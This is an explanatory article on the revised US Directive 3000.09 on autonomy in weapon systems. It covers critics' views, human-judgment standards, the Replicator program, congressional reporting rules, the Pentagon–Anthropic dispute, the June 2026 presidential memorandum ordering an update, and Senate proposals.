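Human Rights Watch called the new limits on the area of an engagement a positive development and saw some value in the rules on modified weapons. The *CEBRI-Journal* paper welcomed both changes. It called repeat reviews especially important for weapons that use machine learning, because their algorithms may change with experience. It also praised the requirement for auditable and explainable technology, which helps investigators find out why a weapon failed and who was responsible. The paper called it regrettable that the Working Group had no place for academics or civil society, and suggested public hearings or written submissions.

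Before formal development, officials now check that a weapon allows for human judgment in its "envisioned planning and employment processes", a phrase added in the revision. The paper objected that the military might later use the weapon in ways nobody had envisioned. Scharre considered the phrase an improvement because a weapon's safety, and even its lawfulness, can depend on how people use it. The directive reduces the risk of unforeseen uses by requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval, and by requiring a new review for a substantially different mission or environment.

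### A clearer route to approval

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that the longer directive might look daunting, but he thought its purpose was to "give a green light to commanders and project managers". He said the 2012 version had left them with more ambiguity, while the new one "makes it easier" because they can see the process they have to go through and the criteria they have to meet. Human Rights Watch cited Klare when it warned that the more specific procedures might accelerate the development of autonomous weapons.

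Klare and Kahn expected much the same effect but disagreed about whether to welcome it. A clear procedure makes it easier to apply for approval without necessarily making approval easier to get. It can also bring more weapons under review, as the clearer definition of a "specific target group" may do. Klare's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more applications, but a weaker reason to expect officials to approve less safe weapons.

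People who think such weapons should not exist object even to more applications. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". In her view, it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as the military follows existing law and ethical principles, and it does nothing to stop them from spreading to other countries. Human Rights Watch observed that the directive allows sales abroad under existing procedures, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons.

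Wareham's description is accurate, and Horowitz had himself said that the directive prohibited no particular weapon. But that description does not show that the revision loosened the rules, because the 2012 version also allowed exports under the same procedures and had no outright ban on developing any type of weapon.

### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The critics compared the directive with the treaty they wanted as well as with the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic call on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under their proposal, other autonomous weapons would be legal only with meaningful human control. The directive includes neither ban, so clearer wording could not have satisfied the critics on this point.

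"Meaningful human control" generally implies more human involvement than "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2016 memorandum quoted in the *CEBRI-Journal* paper, Human Rights Watch argued that control is more likely to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. The missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can overrule after launch, could meet the American standard, but under a standard of control, the lack of any way to stop it would count heavily against it.

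American diplomats have defended the looser standard by arguing that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. But in February 2023, less than a month after Hicks signed the directive, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and only for appropriate human judgment over other military uses of AI. This suggests that the United States objects to the word "control" more because of how much it would rule out than because it is technically inaccurate.

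The declaration was voluntary, like the "code of conduct" that the United States had proposed in 2021. Human Rights Watch reported that the code won little support, whereas more than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross favored a treaty. But governments did not split into two clear camps. The *CEBRI-Journal* paper counts Britain and South Korea among the supporters of meaningful human control, yet both joined the United States in submitting the draft articles of March 2023.

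Kahn argued that outright bans can fail to distinguish between technologies and can leave loopholes for states that want the weapons anyway. A treaty would also do little about countries that refused to join. But national review has a weakness that matters more to other governments, which is that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive and they have no way to check how it conducts the reviews. Human Rights Watch noted that even within the United States, the directive does not cover police forces or border agencies.

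States are discussing a possible treaty in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires decisions to be made by consensus. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), they failed to open formal negotiations on 21 November 2026 because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. The talks among the convention's 128 countries will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

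## The directive in use and the 2026 order to update it

In August 2023, seven months after she signed the directive, Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of drones within two years. The drones would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, published that October, quoted Hicks as saying Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems.

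Her distinction is sound under the 2023 directive. Replicator could deliver thousands of drones without senior review if they were unarmed or semi-autonomous, but a drone that selected its own targets in an attack would still need approval.

Hicks also said that the department had worked with autonomous weapons for decades, citing the Aegis and Phalanx systems, and had "continually gotten better at it". Aegis and Phalanx are defensive weapons of the kind that both versions of the directive exempt from senior review, so their record is weak evidence of how the department would handle attack drones that select targets.

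Replicator's schedule left little time for senior review of weapons that needed it. The Associated Press article *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested that the program might speed up those decisions, though the program also posed immense technological and personnel challenges.

### Silence about reviews

Before the revision, officials would say that no weapon had needed senior review. In 2023 they stopped saying whether any had. At a technology summit that summer, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that "lots of conversations" were always going on about different systems, but that the department could not comment on any particular one. A Pentagon spokesperson repeated this in September. When DefenseScoop asked whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add about weapons that had completed the review or were still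 in it, and gave no explicit reason.

In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said "We have started that process" and indicated that the details were classified. This is the closest thing to public confirmation that reviews had begun, but the expert might have meant only that the department had set up the new procedure. The remark does not show that officials had approved any weapon.

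The department has a plausible reason to keep details of particular weapons secret, since an enemy who knew how a weapon selected its targets could prepare decoys. That reason hardly applies to publishing only the number of reviews.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Seven years earlier it had written that the country was not developing them. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

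### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has meanwhile required the department to report to it in private or in public. According to the Congressional Research Service, three such rules are law, each part of an annual defense authorization act:

- Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
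- Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires a comprehensive report every year, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver of senior review.

The research service does not mention the 30-day limit on waiver notices that appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary.

The waiver rule addresses part of Human Rights Watch's complaint that the department could skip its own review without telling anyone. All three rules provide information, but as the research service describes them, none lets Congress block a weapon or a change of policy. The public will also learn little from them unless the department or the committees release the information.

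### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the directive became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

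Just Security cites the dispute as an example of the directive's definitions entering mainstream debate. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category, but it allows the weapons usually meant by that term after senior review. Anthropic's safeguards therefore ruled out something that Pentagon policy permitted.

The directive could not easily have settled the disagreement. A company that agreed to any lawful use would have had no assurance that the directive would still require senior review or human judgment a year later. The Pentagon also had reason not to depend on software whose supplier could decide which military uses were acceptable.

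### The presidential order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. It also requires a review of the directive every year. The section refers to Hegseth as the "Secretary of War", a secondary title that the administration introduced in September 2025.

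Under section 3(a), the update and the yearly reviews should account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and keep the directive consistent with the policy in section 2 of the memorandum. The section does not list any specific clauses of the directive to change.

Section 2 could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum's introduction attributes "undue bureaucracy" to previous administrations. Officials who wanted to shorten senior review could cite both passages. But officials could also defend the review by citing section 2's requirements that AI be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, and that commanders remain accountable. The memorandum never mentions senior review or "appropriate levels of human judgment".

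The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". As with the "governable" principle, it is unclear whether a missile out of radio contact could meet this definition.

Section 2 also requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. This requirement is relevant to the Anthropic dispute, although the memorandum names no company. Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

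The focus on AI doesn't fully match the directive's scope, because an update centered on AI might neglect autonomous weapons that use ordinary software, such as the Harpy.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Section 5(f) gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The new rules for approving weapons were due a month before those methods, even though the approvals might rely on them.

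CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observed that the memorandum placed the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is far more frequent than the old ten-year limit required. It could let officials correct a bad definition quickly, but a weapons program that takes several years to complete could face different rules at its second approval than at its first.

### The Senate committee's draft

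Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, which would prevent Hegseth from abolishing the review by issuing a new directive.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, it also specifies what a weapon needs in order to meet the standard:

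- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data
- a method of intervening in or terminating its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These conditions go further than the 2023 directive, which requires only some autonomous weapons to let an operator stop an engagement. The missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can overrule after launch, would probably not meet them unless an automatic shutdown counted as a method of termination. The draft uses the American phrase "human judgment", but its conditions come closer to the "meaningful human control" that American diplomats have resisted.

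The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft also relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

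Most of this text came from a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also included much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, described Kelly's part as a guarantee that people keep authority over lethal force. Unlike the three reporting rules, these provisions were still proposals when they left the committee and had to pass both chambers of Congress.

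### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) argued that weakening safeguards in the update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an allied country might withdraw American access to its bases or airspace after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

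He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. They covered:

1. how the new directive would prevent friendly fire
2. whether the department had assessed the danger that enemies would exploit incidents to undermine American access abroad
3. how it was balancing speed against enemy manipulation
4. what protected civilians in host countries
5. whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory
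6. which staff worked on preventing and responding to civilian harm, including at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization.

Gallego was objecting to what the update might do, since the memorandum did not order the department to weaken anything. But his concern about manipulation was specific enough to use in judging the new text. An update that shortened or relaxed the directive's testing against adaptive adversaries would increase the danger he described.

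His first and last questions also covered software that recommends targets to people. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, as the Congressional Research Service notes. If an update kept the same scope, other policies would still govern much of that software.

### Proposals to change the definitions

The order also prompted debate about what the directive should cover. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a "relatively obscure" document now central to an argument in Washington about whether the government had adequate safeguards for bombing with AI.

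Just Security argued that the definitions needed an update but that an overhaul was unnecessary. Its examples indicate where the present wording is weak. A limit on the time between selection and attack would make it clearer how to classify the drone swarm that arrives after the tanks have scattered. For drones whose software can do more than their operators intend, the department could classify weapons by capability instead of intended use. That would answer Gubrud's old objection but also send many more weapons to senior review, including some that nobody plans to use autonomously.

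CSIS proposed a larger change, which would treat an AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right and revise the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. This would address a problem that can arise when separate programs buy the sensors, the software that picks targets and the missile. The missile's buyers might consider it semi-autonomous because it only flies to the target it receives, even if software selected that target.

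The missile would not qualify as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions, because no operator chose the target, but the definitions do not make clear which of the three programs should apply for review. Treating the whole chain as one weapon would solve that problem, but reviewers would then have to decide where the chain begins. If it began with any software that sorts intelligence, the three approving officials could have to review much of the military's computing.

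Members of the House considered dealing with such software separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House draft of the defense bill would make the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover planning and target development without broadening the definition of a weapon.

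### Where the update stands

News and web searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no report of a new directive. On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023 with no amendments.

The evidence does not rule out an unpublicized update. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is cleared for public release, but a successor might not be. The official list includes directives that only people with a department certificate can open, such as one on countering small drones. It still gives their numbers, titles and dates, so a restricted update would probably appear there too. Under section 251, the department would also have to notify the defense committees within 30 days, though the committees could choose not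 to publish the notice.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers the Pentagon's planned new headquarters for drone warfare but does not mention the directive.

Without an updated directive, the 2023 rules on senior review, exemptions, the Working Group and the AI Ethical Principles appear to remain in force. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and its final section gives outside parties no right to enforce it in court.
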